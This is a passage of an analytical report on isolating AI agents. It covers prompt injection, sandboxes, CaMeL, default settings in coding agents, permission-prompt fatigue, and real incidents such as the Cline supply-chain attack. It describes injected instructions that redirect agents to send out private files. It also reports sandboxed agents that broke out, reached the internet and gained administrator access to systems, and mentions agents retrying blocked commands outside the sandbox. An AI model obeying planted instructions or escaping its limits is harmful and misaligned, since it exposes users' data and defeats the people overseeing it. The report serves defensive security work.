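Everything the model does, such as opening a file or a website, goes through step 3, where the runtime can refuse the request, much as a kernel can refuse a system call. But the runtime receives only a request to read a file or send a message, without any information about which piece of text led the model to make it.

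### How a web page can redirect an agent

Suppose the third shop's page includes an instruction for any AI assistant to email the household's accounts to a certain address. The runtime adds the page to the context, which also contains the user's request, and the model may follow both. If it does, it requests the accounts file and then an email, and the runtime fetches the file and sends the email. Both tools work correctly, and the user is authorized to do both things. The agent may still report the price of a washing machine at the end, so the user notices nothing.

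This is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in the material an agent reads as if they came from the user. The thief in the earlier example had to persuade someone to install a letter-writing program, but this one only had to publish a web page. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives another example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). A company uses a model to score job applications, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve the application.

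Older systems had similar flaws, and engineers fixed them by separating commands from data. People could once control the telephone network by whistling into a phone, because control signals and voices shared a line. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recounts that AT&T couldn't fix this until it redesigned its switches to carry the two on different channels. The Blaster worm hid instructions in an overlong name, and newer processors let Windows mark memory as data only, so that instructions hidden there wouldn't run. Text entered in a website's form could run as a database command until programmers began sending the command and the text separately.

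Nobody has found an equally reliable fix for language models. David C explains that a model processes all text the same way, by predicting what comes next, so it has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Developers can mark the data or train the model to give it less weight, but the model can still confuse the two. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection.

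Newer models resist planted instructions better. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) ran each of five models 949 times on tasks containing such instructions. The attacks succeeded in 36.1 percent of runs with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, in 1.5 percent with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and in none with OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

This is the best argument for relying on the model alone, but zero successful attacks in 949 runs against GPT-5.5 is still compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4 percent. At that rate, a criminal who put the same text in front of a million agents would succeed about 4,000 times. The benchmark's attacks also don't adapt to the model the way a determined attacker's would. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers succeeded against every leading model tested.

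Agents can't ignore every instruction they find. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that an agent often has to read the manual for an unfamiliar service or follow a link on a page to finish its job. Agents need such instructions to do useful work, just as MS-DOS games needed direct access to the video card.

### The outer boundary

An agent can have two kinds of boundary. The outer one surrounds the whole agent and limits which files, network addresses and passwords it can reach. The inner one would stop untrusted text from steering the agent's more powerful actions. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead describes five boundaries, including one between agents that work together.

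Existing operating-system tools can enforce the outer boundary. An agent can run under its own user account, in a virtual machine, or in a container, which is a restricted view of the computer that Linux can give to a group of processes. Companies package such tools for agents, as Microsoft does with its Execution Containers. If the washing-machine agent's sandbox leaves out the family's medical records, no web page can make the agent send them, even if the model misinterprets the page.

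Pirch and colleagues tested how well this works in four open-source agents that run on a user's own computer:

- **OpenClaw** is the most popular and can install extra skills, which are written descriptions of how to do a job, sometimes with their own programs.
- **IronClaw** is a rewrite that puts security first.
- **Nanobot** is a deliberately small agent.
- **NemoClaw**, from the chip company Nvidia, runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox.

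The researchers ran each agent in a virtual machine, which they reset before every test. A monitor in the kernel recorded what the agent did, so they didn't have to trust the agent's own account. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three tries. Some attacks didn't apply to agents that lacked the relevant feature.

| Successful attacks | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
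|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against the sandbox | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Against isolation between users, skills and memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| All types | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

The sandbox attacks were attempts to change the agent's own code or settings, or to read its stored passwords and standing instructions. OpenClaw doesn't use a sandbox by default and failed every test. The other three stopped nearly all of these attacks. Nanobot had the best result, but only because the researchers switched its sandbox on. Its developers leave it off by default because it works only on Linux.

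A sandbox can also have gaps. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident during OpenAI's internal training and testing, when the company had disabled some of its models' safeguards. Agents in separate sandboxes could reach a shared service for downloading software. They used it to communicate with each other and reach the wider internet, then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. No outside attacker was directing them. The paper attributes the failure to how OpenAI built the sandbox, and argues that the incident doesn't show that sandboxes are useless against capable models. That seems fair, but large shared services are hard to make safe, and agents are much better at finding gaps than the faulty programs of 1995 were.

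### Access that the task really needs

Even a sandbox without gaps has to let the agent do its job. The washing-machine agent needs the three shops' websites and the accounts file, where the user asked it to note a price. A strict sandbox could block every other site and file, but it would still have to allow contact with the attacker's site, because the malicious sentence is on the third shop's page. If the agent can send information to that site as well as read from it, it can send the attacker the accounts without breaking any of the sandbox's rules.

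A sandbox controls what information an agent can reach, but not what the agent does with it afterward. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read a company's internal data, summarize it and write a report. Each permission is reasonable by itself, but together they can let the agent leak a secret outside the company.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines 11 real attacks on agents and finds that all 11 involved information going somewhere it shouldn't have. In about half of them, the agent also had more access than it needed. Tighter sandboxes would have helped in those cases but might have made little difference in the others. The researchers chose the cases as illustrations, so the proportions may not hold for attacks in general.

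The right amount of access also changes with every request. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a programmer who asks a browser agent to comment on item 745 in a project's list of problems. The only access the agent needs on the site is to open item 745 and write in its comment box. The programmer then asks for a summary of item 745, which only requires reading it.

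The developer of a phone app can list its permissions in advance because the app does a fixed set of jobs. Nobody knows an agent's job until the user types a request. Another model could work out the permissions from the request, but it could make mistakes, and an attacker might be able to fool it. Starting each task with an empty context would be safer, but the agent would lose what it had learned in earlier tasks.

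### One context for everything

Pirch and colleagues compare an agent to an operating system. The model is like an untrusted user, because anyone might trick it. The runtime corresponds to the kernel, tools to system calls, skills to programs, and the context to a process's memory.

An operating system gives each process its own memory, but all four agents put trusted and untrusted text into one context, so the output of one tool could influence how the agent used the next. Pirch and colleagues found no deliberate attempt to prevent this in any of them, including NemoClaw, which had the most complete sandbox. NemoClaw stopped four of the five attacks on its sandbox but none of the five attacks on isolation between users, skills and memory.

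Those five tests don't measure prompt injection directly. Three involved a second person who could send the agent messages, for example to read another user's conversations. A household agent with only one user would be less exposed to those attacks. The other two involved a malicious skill that read another skill's private records or changed the agent's memory, which could happen to anyone who installs skills from strangers.

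Pirch and colleagues mostly used one freely available model. When they repeated the tests on IronClaw with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5, most of the attacks still worked, although some needed different wording. The weakness therefore seems to lie mainly in how developers build these agents. They suggest giving each tool call a fresh context with only the information it needs, and passing results on through a narrow channel, similar to the way separate processes exchange data.

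### Which protections are missing

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checks today's agents for each of 116 mechanisms described in standard operating-systems textbooks. Ring 0 is a processor's highest privilege level, and the title means that agents act with all of their user's authority unless someone restricts them.

| Result | Meaning | Example | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
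| Equivalent | Works much as in an operating system | Reading files | 11 |
| Degraded | Exists, but the protection depends on the model's obedience or on an incomplete check | Limits on folders that bind only one tool | 26 |
| Missing | No counterpart found | A memory limit for each task | 65 |
| Changed | Exists, but behaves differently | An activity log that the agent itself can alter | 14 |

Most of the mechanisms that agents lack are protections. Of the 11 equivalents they do have, seven are everyday functions and four are protections between the agent and the computer it runs on. Agents therefore have part of an outer boundary but almost no protections inside it.

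The figure of 65 gives a missing debugger the same weight as a missing privilege boundary, so it doesn't measure danger. Some gaps also matter less than they seem to, because the computer running the agent can limit the whole agent's memory even if the agent can't limit the memory of a single task. 84 of the 116 verdicts come from reasoning about the products' documentation and design, without a test or a published measurement.

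Li and colleagues tested 25 of the mechanisms on three coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. The results matched 16 of their verdicts and refined another seven. The other two changed from "missing" to "degraded" because some protection turned out to exist. So the map is probably about right for these products, though it may slightly understate their protection.

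One gap found in testing was the lack of a clock that an agent can trust. When a tool gave a false time, the agents accepted it in all 15 test runs. When a note gave a false date, they accepted it in none of 30 runs, because the model could check the computer's clock. An agent that believes the wrong date might accept an expired security certificate or install new software while its company has forbidden changes.

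The study also explains why developers can't create the inner boundary by writing rules into an agent's instructions. Security engineers have judged protections since the 1970s by whether they check every access, resist tampering, and are simple enough to verify. An instruction such as "stay in this folder" meets none of these criteria. It reaches the model in the same context as the text it is supposed to control, and the model may follow either one.

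### Is the model a user or a processor?

Pirch and colleagues treat the model as an untrusted user and its context as memory. Li and colleagues treat the model and its context together as the processor, and leave both out of their count.

The choice of analogy affects what a solution would look like. If the context is like memory, developers can divide it using today's models, as operating systems divided memory in the 1960s. If the model is like the processor, it resembles the single-mode 8088 in the first IBM PC, because it has no restricted mode for text from strangers. A complete fix might then require a different kind of model, as PCs needed a new processor, the 80286.

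Neither comparison is exact. A kernel can refuse a user's request without knowing the reason for it, but whether a model's request to send an email is right may depend entirely on the reason. Nobody can prove what a language model will do with a given instruction, as people could for the 8088. The studies do agree that the checks have to be in ordinary software outside the model, because text can't override that software's rules.

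### CaMeL, an inner boundary that works

CaMeL, a 2025 system that builds an inner boundary out of ordinary models, develops an idea from the programmer Simon Willison. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), Willison proposed dividing an assistant's work between two models. One plans and can use tools but never sees untrusted text, while the other reads untrusted text but has no tools.

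Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how Google DeepMind's researchers extended this. Suppose a user asks the assistant to look up Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about a meeting the next day:

1. The planning model sees only this request. It writes a short program with three steps: get the last email, find Bob's address in it, and send the reminder to that address.
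2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email without showing it to the planning model.
3. The reading model looks through the email and returns an address. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted, because it came from an untrusted email.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter applies a rule about where data may go. If the user already trusts this address, the reminder goes out. If not, the interpreter asks the user.

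Suppose the email came from an attacker and contains an order to delete every message in the mailbox. The reading model might try to follow the order, but it has no tools, and the plan has no step that deletes anything. The email can supply a value for the plan to use but can't add a step, much as a program making a system call can supply a file's name but can't choose where in the kernel to jump.

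The attacker could instead write that Bob has a new address and give their own. The plan would then run exactly as written but send the message to the attacker. Willison's original design had this flaw. CaMeL's fourth step catches the attack because the address is unfamiliar and labeled untrusted.

That step also brings back the old problem that someone has to write and update the rules, and the user has to answer questions about unfamiliar addresses. Willison worries that many such questions would cause approval fatigue, as Windows Vista's prompts seem to have done. He hopes good default rules will limit the number of questions.

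### What the fixed plan costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how many ordinary tasks agents could finish with and without CaMeL. They used 112 tasks from industrial maintenance, such as listing the sensors that might reveal an overheating compressor. In each task, one agent divided the work among four specialists.

| Model | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 21.4 |
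| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 5.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 16.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 20.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 43.8 |

Each percentage has a margin of error of about six to nine points. The researchers expect the loss to shrink as models improve. GPT-5.5's small loss fits that expectation, but Fable 5 lost about as much as the older and weaker Gemini 2.5 Pro.

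Most of the failures happened because the planning model had to commit to a plan before seeing any results. If one of the washing-machine shops lists its prices on a separate page, an ordinary agent can find the link and open it, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan allowed for that. Sometimes a specialist couldn't find data for the right machine or dates and returned something similar instead, and the agent continued with the plan as if the data were correct.

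CaMeL's rules about data were switched off in these tests, so the tests measure only how much the fixed plan limits the agent. Strict rules would probably block some more tasks or interrupt the user more often.

Other researchers found much larger drops in the number of tasks completed. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks in a standard test but finished only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system, which lets the agent choose each step as it goes, finished 59. Peters-Gill and colleagues used the same 97 tasks, divided among several agents, and found that the number finished with CaMeL depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.5 finished 71, compared with 84 without CaMeL, and GPT-4.1 finished 37 with it.

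The researchers' interests may matter too. *SecureClaw* compared CaMeL with a rival of its own, and one of Peters-Gill's co-authors helped create CaMeL. Speed is another drawback, since *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than simpler defenses that filter or mark untrusted text.

### Agents that work together or use a screen

CaMeL protects one agent at a time, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this isn't quite enough when agents work together. In the test with planted instructions, giving every agent its own CaMeL cut the attack success rate from an average of 12.9 percent to 0.2 percent. In each remaining attack, one agent correctly treated a piece of text as untrusted, then included it in a message to a second agent, which took the whole message as an instruction from its user.

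Their successor, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions between agents separately from untrusted data, as the redesigned telephone network carried control signals separately from voices. None of the 4,745 attacks on it succeeded. It lowered the success rate on the maintenance tasks by another 3.2 points on average, a difference small enough that it could be partly due to chance.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because they normally look at the screen before every click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the planning model writes one large plan in advance, with branches for whatever might appear. The average plan had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five tool calls and four branches in CaMeL's earlier tests. The resulting agents kept at most 57 percent of the performance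 that leading models reach without the protection. That figure may be too high, because the paper's scoring can count a task as finished if any one of several attempts succeeds.

Even with a fixed plan, the agent can misread the screen, and a misleading page can make it take the wrong branch of that plan. CaMeL's data rules help little here, because rules can restrict who receives an email, but a click at a given point on the screen could do almost anything. Foerster and colleagues had a second model check the first model's reading of the screen, but attackers can sometimes fool both.

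Some inner boundaries are simpler but give up even more flexibility. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes designs that make an agent safer by preventing it from taking on arbitrary tasks. David C recommends a rule that came out of a discussion between Willison and another programmer: when a model reads something from another person, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent that had just read a stranger's email could then do only what the user would let that stranger do. The rule is easy to understand and needs no elaborate plan, but it would prevent much of what people want from an assistant that reads their email and acts on it.

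## What agent platforms isolate in 2026, and what holds them back

Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenClaw all run on a person's own computer and come with a sandbox in 2026, but only Codex turns it on by default. The price of isolation explains much of the delay on home computers but little of the delay with agents. Compatibility is a bigger obstacle for agents, because people use them to reach their existing files, accounts and tools, and a sandbox cuts off some of that access. Several products have relied on permission prompts instead, but Claude Code users approve nearly all the prompts they see.

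### Which agents have a sandbox by default

As with home computers, default settings are a better measure of isolation than a list of features, because a product can have a sandbox that is off by default. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* and OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* describe sandboxes that the user has to turn on. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes one that Codex turns on by default. The agent in Zed, a code editor, has also started in a sandbox since version 1.14.

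The table also includes two agents that operate a browser or the whole screen, one of them from Google's *Gemini CLI settings (/settings command)*. Coding agents do much of their work through shell commands, which are typed instructions that run other programs.

| Agent | Sandbox on by default? | What the sandbox restricts | How to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | Shell commands can write only to the project folder and a temporary folder, and need approval to contact a new site | The user types /sandbox to turn it on |
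| Codex | Yes | Commands can write only to the project folder and temporary folders, and can't use the network | A launch option nicknamed "yolo" removes the sandbox and all approval requests |
| Gemini CLI | No | On a Mac, the standard profile stops writing outside the project folder but leaves the network open | A launch option or a setting turns it on |
| OpenClaw | No | Tools run in a container with no network and none of the user's own folders | A setting turns it on, once the user has built the container's contents |
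| Zed's agent | Yes, but not in ordinary Windows shells | The terminal and web-fetching tools can't write outside the project or use the network | The agent asks for more access when it needs it |
| Gemini CLI's browser agent | No | Optional settings make it ask before sensitive actions and block file uploads | The user turns on each setting |
| Claude Code's screen control | No, it uses the real desktop | Nothing, but the user must approve each app | Approval prompts |

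The entries for Codex and OpenClaw describe the products as of June and July 2026.

Codex has other cautious defaults besides its sandbox. It recommends read-only access in folders without version control, where the user has no record of past changes to help undo damage. Its web searches return pages from an index that OpenAI maintains, which makes it harder for an attacker to reach Codex with instructions planted on a live page. OpenAI still warns users not to trust the results.

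The agents that operate a browser or a screen have the weakest default limits of the seven, even though they may read a lot of text from strangers. By default, Google's browser agent can fill in a form or run a script on a page without asking first. Claude Code's screen control asks for approval once for each app, so after a user approves an email program, the agent can act in it without asking again.

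Google stopped serving Gemini CLI to free users and individual subscribers on June 18, 2026, and moved them to a successor, Antigravity CLI, according to TechRadar's *Google is making Gemini CLI users switch to its new Antigravity 2.0*. Companies with licenses and customers with paid access keys can still use Gemini CLI, as Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026) reported. Sandboxing still seems to be off by default in the new product, according to *Antigravity CLI docs, condensed*, an unofficial summary. DeepakNess, in *Antigravity's new Terminal Sandboxing is here*, found the same default when Google added a sandbox to the Antigravity code editor.

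Windows users have fewer choices than Mac users. On Windows, Claude Code and Zed can isolate commands only inside WSL, a Linux system that runs within Windows, while Codex has a sandbox for Windows itself.

### Microsoft Execution Containers

Microsoft has built a boundary for agents into Windows, called Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), so that developers don't each have to build their own. It released an early preview in June 2026. The general release for Windows 11 followed on October 7 (eSecurity Planet, *Microsoft Execution Containers GA*, 2026).

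Microsoft's release announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, explains who does what:

1. The agent's developer, or a company's IT administrator, writes a policy that lists the files and network addresses the agent may use.
2. MXC chooses a type of container that can enforce the policy.
3. The developer's software runs the agent's tools, the code it generates or the whole agent inside that container.
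4. If the agent tries to do something the policy doesn't allow, the container blocks it. The policy is outside the agent's control, so the agent can't give itself more access.

In the announcement's example, a company asks a coding agent to update its website. The agent needs to change the site's files and read the live server's settings, but it shouldn't change those settings. Even with no attacker involved, it might change them as a shortcut and break the site. With MXC, the policy can make the settings read-only, so the agent can't change them even if it tries.

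Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes two forms of isolation. Process isolation keeps the agent's code in the user's own Windows session but restricts which files and websites it can reach. It starts quickly and adds little overhead, so Microsoft recommends it for coding agents. Session isolation runs the agent under a separate user account, with its own desktop, clipboard and input devices. Android separates apps by account in a similar way.

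Programs in the same session share more than files, so an agent in the user's session might read a password the user has just copied or send a click to another program's window. Session isolation prevents both and lets Windows record which actions came from the agent and which from the user. At first, however, Microsoft planned to support only sessions without an interactive desktop, which seems to exclude agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking.

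Agents don't have to use MXC. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* says only that tool calls and code "can run inside containers", while the agent itself runs in the user's session. A developer who ignores MXC can still sell an agent with all of its user's authority. Companies can require MXC through Intune, Microsoft's service for managing office computers, but most households have no administrator to do that.

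Several developers have adopted MXC voluntarily. GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent, uses process isolation for the code it generates, and OpenClaw can run inside MXC on Windows. Nvidia built the Windows version of OpenShell, its sandbox for agents, on MXC. But Microsoft's earlier sandboxes for desktop programs were optional too, and most developers didn't use them.

### The remaining cost is mostly work

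Cost is a much weaker obstacle to isolating agents than it was to isolating programs on home computers. In 1993 the extra memory Windows NT needed added almost a quarter to the price of an average desktop. The sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex use tools that are free on any recent computer: Seatbelt, which is part of macOS, and Bubblewrap, a small program for Linux.

The delay also seems to be short. Google calls the overhead of its containers "minimal after first build", and Docker, which makes the most widely used container software, says its sandboxes for agents start in seconds. Both companies are describing their own products, and neither gives a measurement. Still, a few seconds matter little in a task that takes an agent several minutes.

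Claude Code and Codex use the same two sandboxing mechanisms on the same computers, yet Anthropic leaves its sandbox off and OpenAI turns its own on. This is the best evidence that overhead isn't what holds sandboxing back, because if the mechanisms were too slow or used too many resources, OpenAI would have had the same reason to leave them off.

Some alternatives to a sandbox use more computing. Codex can send approval requests to a second model instead of the user, and OpenAI warns that these extra calls can add to a customer's usage. The drawback of an inner boundary such as CaMeL is that agents using it finish fewer tasks.

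Stronger isolation may use more of a computer's capacity. Microsoft plans to add very small virtual machines to MXC for riskier work, because agents are getting better at escaping from lighter sandboxes. It expects these machines to use less capacity than full virtual machines.

The larger obstacle is the work of setting up a sandbox. An OpenClaw user has to install Docker, run a long command to build the container's contents, and change a setting. The standard container doesn't include Node, a common program that some of OpenClaw's skills need. To install it when the container starts, the user must give the container network access, let it change its own system files, and run it with administrator powers inside the container. Each step removes one of the container's usual protections. The user can avoid this by building a custom container, which takes more work.

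Claude Code's sandbox needs two extra packages on Linux, and recent versions of Ubuntu also need a new security profile. Cursor, another coding agent, saves its customers some of this work by including the Ubuntu profile with its desktop program. But on a Mac, Claude Code's sandbox needs no extra software, and Anthropic leaves it off by default there too. So installation can't be the main reason it is off.

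Sandboxes also need work after installation. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because users have to configure each new capability. The University of Cambridge's *Docker Sandboxes for agentic AI* advises engineers to start with a short list of permitted websites and extend it for each project. They keep the list with the project's files, so a colleague can review every addition. This is sensible for a team of engineers, but hardly any household would do it.

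Configuring a sandbox takes effort for each new task, whereas a family had to buy the memory that Windows NT needed only once, and its price fell every year. The effort will shrink only if developers find better defaults or automate the work. Gemini CLI has a feature that tries to automate it by having a model write security rules for each request, based on what the user typed. Google leaves that feature off by default too.

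### Limits remove some of what agents are for

Compatibility is at least as strong an obstacle to isolating agents as it was to isolating programs on home computers. Companies update their agents constantly, so few people depend on an old agent. But people do depend on older tools that the agent has to run, and many of those tools were designed to have open access to the computer.

In Claude Code's sandbox, a command can reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each site's name against a list of permitted ones. Tools that support proxies work once the user has approved the site. Most database programs try to connect directly, so they fail even when the user has approved the destination. MS-DOS programs failed on Windows NT for much the same reason when they tried to control hardware that had no stand-in driver.

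Anthropic lists other tools that break:

- Docker doesn't work inside the sandbox.
- On a Mac, the command-line tools for GitHub and Google Cloud may be unable to make secure connections.
- Copying text to the clipboard can fail.
- A command on Linux can't reach a test server that the programmer has started outside the sandbox.

Users often respond by loosening the sandbox's restrictions. *Claude Code Sandbox*, a guide from the software firm makandra, lets the agent use all local sockets, which connect programs on the same computer. The firm's tests need one of these sockets to reach a database, but the sandbox software can't allow that one alone. The firm accepts the risk because otherwise the agent couldn't run the tests, or would have to work outside the sandbox more often. Anthropic warns in its documentation that access to Docker's socket effectively gives a program access to the whole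 computer.

Even a narrow exception can be dangerous. Suppose a programmer lets the agent run one Docker command outside the sandbox. That command follows instructions in a file in the project folder, where the agent can write. The agent, or an attacker who has misled it, can change those instructions and then run the command with the user's full access.

Some failures come from a sandbox's rules rather than from old tools. In *Sandboxed terminal looses ability to use venv/node_modules (or anything in .gitignore)*, a complaint on Google's developer forum, a programmer reports that Antigravity's sandbox blocked every file listed in .gitignore, which programmers use to keep files out of version control. The programmer assumed that Google wanted to protect passwords, which are often stored in such files. But the list also covers the project's installed tools, so the agent could no longer run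 them. The suggested workarounds included emptying the list.

Agents have one advantage over the programs of 1995. A blocked agent can read the error message and try another method, whereas a blocked MS-DOS game simply failed. When Claude Code's sandbox blocks a connection, the result returned to the model names the blocked site. Gemini CLI can ask the user to give a command extra permissions for a single run, and Zed's agent has to give a reason when it asks. A developer can therefore choose a strict default without making every unforeseen task impossible.

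The same flexibility can weaken the sandbox. When a command fails, Claude Code may retry it outside the sandbox. Depending on the settings, the user or a second model decides whether to allow the retry, or an existing rule allows it without a prompt. Administrators and users can turn these retries off.

For coding, Codex and Zed show that a company can make a sandbox the default despite these problems. A programmer's work mostly stays in one folder, which gives the sandbox a clear boundary. A household assistant has no such folder, because it may need email, a bank's website and the family accounts in a single afternoon. Home users replaced most of their 16-bit programs in about six years, but time may not help much with assistants, because people will still want them to read their email.

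### Users approve almost everything

Approval fatigue is a stronger obstacle for agents than it was for Windows Vista, and the evidence for it is better. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved about 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as they saw more. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published that August, puts the approval rate at 97 percent. The approval rates for Vista were 89 and 91 percent.

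As with Vista, these rates alone don't prove that people are careless. But Anthropic also tested how many dangerous commands people would stop. Hyrax, a software blog, reports the results:

| Who reviewed the commands | Dangerous commands stopped, out of 1,053 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People | 143 | 13.6% |
| Anthropic's classifier, a model that judges each action | 937 | 89% |

People stopped about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

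Anthropic ran this test on its own product and used the result to justify a change it wanted to make. The testers may also have been less careful than people protecting their own files. But the gap is so wide that more motivated testers would probably only have narrowed it.

Claude Code's users seem to read some requests. According to Hyrax, they reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes before starting a task. Many of the rejected plans were probably unhelpful rather than unsafe, but the figure suggests people pay more attention to one large decision than to dozens of small ones.

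A sandbox leaves users far fewer small decisions, because the agent can run commands inside it without asking. Learn Anthropic's *Claude Code Sandboxing*, a summary of Anthropic's 2025 announcement, says that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84 percent in internal tests. A user who would have seen 100 prompts would then see 16, which would keep them in the early part of the session, when people still stop only about 17 percent of dangerous commands. Most of the sandbox's protection must therefore come from blocking access rather than from making users more careful.

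In August 2026, about ten months after it began offering this sandbox, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for individual subscribers and small teams. In this mode, the classifier reviews actions in place of the user. The sandbox is still off by default, but users can turn it on and use it with the classifier.

The classifier is better than a tired user, though it missed 116 of the dangerous commands. If an attacker tried ten commands, each with an independent 11 percent chance of getting past the classifier, at least one would succeed about 69 percent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide. Anthropic says that any defense based on probabilities will sometimes miss. A sandbox that blocks access to a file will block every attempt to open it, unless the sandbox has a bug.

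The classifier can also stop actions that a sandbox can't, such as deleting a month of work in the project folder, which the sandbox allows because the agent has permission to write there. A product that used both by default would be safer than one that used either alone.

### What sellers gain and what buyers can see

Competition on capability still discourages strict limits. Anthropic promoted auto mode partly by saying that business customers who used it finished about 25 percent more pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. Those customers chose to use auto mode, so they may already have been more productive. Still, promoting the figure shows that Anthropic expects buyers to care about output, which a sandbox that needs frequent configuration would lower.

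A sandbox can also help to sell an agent, because it lets people leave the agent to work alone. In 1995, isolation gave home users fewer crashes but did not let them do anything new. Anthropic's 2025 announcement, *Beyond permission prompts*, presented the sandbox as a way to make Claude Code more secure and more autonomous. Docker advertises a safe way to run agents without approval prompts, and Zed's developers say they built their sandbox partly because approving every action is tedious.

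This gives agent developers a better reason to cooperate than many PC developers had. Petri's *How Microsoft Execution Containers Define Boundaries for AI Agents* reports that OpenClaw's creator approached Microsoft about working together, and that the project became a test case for MXC. Security companies, by contrast, objected when Microsoft first tried to move their products out of the Windows kernel.

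Coding agents also don't tie customers to one product as firmly as operating systems did. A programmer who moves from Claude Code to Codex keeps the same files and tools, so a safer agent doesn't need thousands of compatible programs before people can switch to it. Agents that hold years of a family's notes and account connections might be harder to leave.

Buyers still have trouble judging what they get, because companies use the word "sandbox" for very different limits. Suppose a malicious web page tells an agent to run a command that sends the household accounts to a thief, and the accounts are outside the project folder. With each sandbox turned on in its standard form, the result would vary:

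- **Gemini CLI on a Mac:** The command can read the accounts and send them, because the standard profile allows wide reading and leaves the network open.
- **Claude Code:** The command can read the accounts, but needs approval to contact the thief's site.
- **Codex:** The command can't send anything unless the user, or a reviewing model, allows network access.
- **OpenClaw:** The command can't find the accounts, because the container doesn't include them, and it has no network either.

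All four platforms have a sandbox, but a comparison chart that showed only this would be of little use to buyers. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, covers only shell commands. Its tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, and some helper programs that Claude Code starts have the user's full access.

Products also differ in what they do when the sandbox can't start. Claude Code by default runs commands without it, Cursor asks the user to approve them, and Devin's command-line agent refuses to start. A buyer would learn of these differences only from the documentation or when the sandbox fails.

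Anderson's argument about buyers who can't see quality therefore applies to agents too, though less to coding agents than to household ones. Programmers can read the documentation and inspect the code of Anthropic's sandbox, which is public. Their employers can also choose the settings for them. *Running Codex safely* says that OpenAI's own settings require Codex to stay in its sandbox and restrict the sites it can contact. Anthropic lets administrators force Claude Code's sandbox on for a whole organization.

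The result resembles the late 1990s, when many companies installed Windows NT while families got Windows 98. In 2026, companies can require isolation for every agent their staff use, and they employ people who can fix what isolation breaks. Households mostly get the developer's default, which for Claude Code and OpenClaw is no sandbox.

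## Pressures that could shorten the delay, and the competing forecasts

Accidents, new European laws and demands from large customers are all pushing agent developers toward isolation. In 2026 these pressures changed how AI companies run their own tests and what employers can require of their staff, but did little to change the default settings that households get. Forecasters mostly expect people to keep adopting agents anyway. They disagree about whether developers know how to make agents safe, the way Microsoft already knew how to isolate programs in 1995.

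### Failures on users' own computers

By late April 2026, five months after its release, OpenClaw had more than 100 recorded vulnerabilities, including 5 critical and 41 severe ones, according to Pirch and colleagues. In February, VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware, documented hundreds of malicious skills for it. OpenClaw was one of the most popular projects on GitHub, so many people were looking for its flaws. A less popular agent might have just as many flaws that nobody has found.

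A sandbox would have contained part of this. A malicious skill that comes with its own program can't steal the family's tax records from a container that doesn't include them, but it can still misuse an email account that the agent needs for its work.

Some users exposed their agents by accident. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' defenses by attacking them, found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet. A stranger who opened one could read the agent's passwords and months of private messages. Blocking unrequested connections by default, as Windows XP did from 2004, would have prevented most of this exposure.

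A more elaborate attack, on the coding agent Cline, began with prompt injection:

1. Cline's developers used an AI agent to sort the problem reports that people posted on the project's page. Anyone could start that agent by posting a report.
2. On January 28, 2026, an attacker posted a report whose title contained an instruction to install a package.
3. The attacker exploited several more flaws to get a malicious package into an official Cline update.
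4. The update installed OpenClaw, with full access, on thousands of computers whose owners had not asked for it.

An agent that sorts reports needs to read them and perhaps attach a label. If Cline's developers had given it only that much authority, the instruction in step 2 would have achieved nothing.

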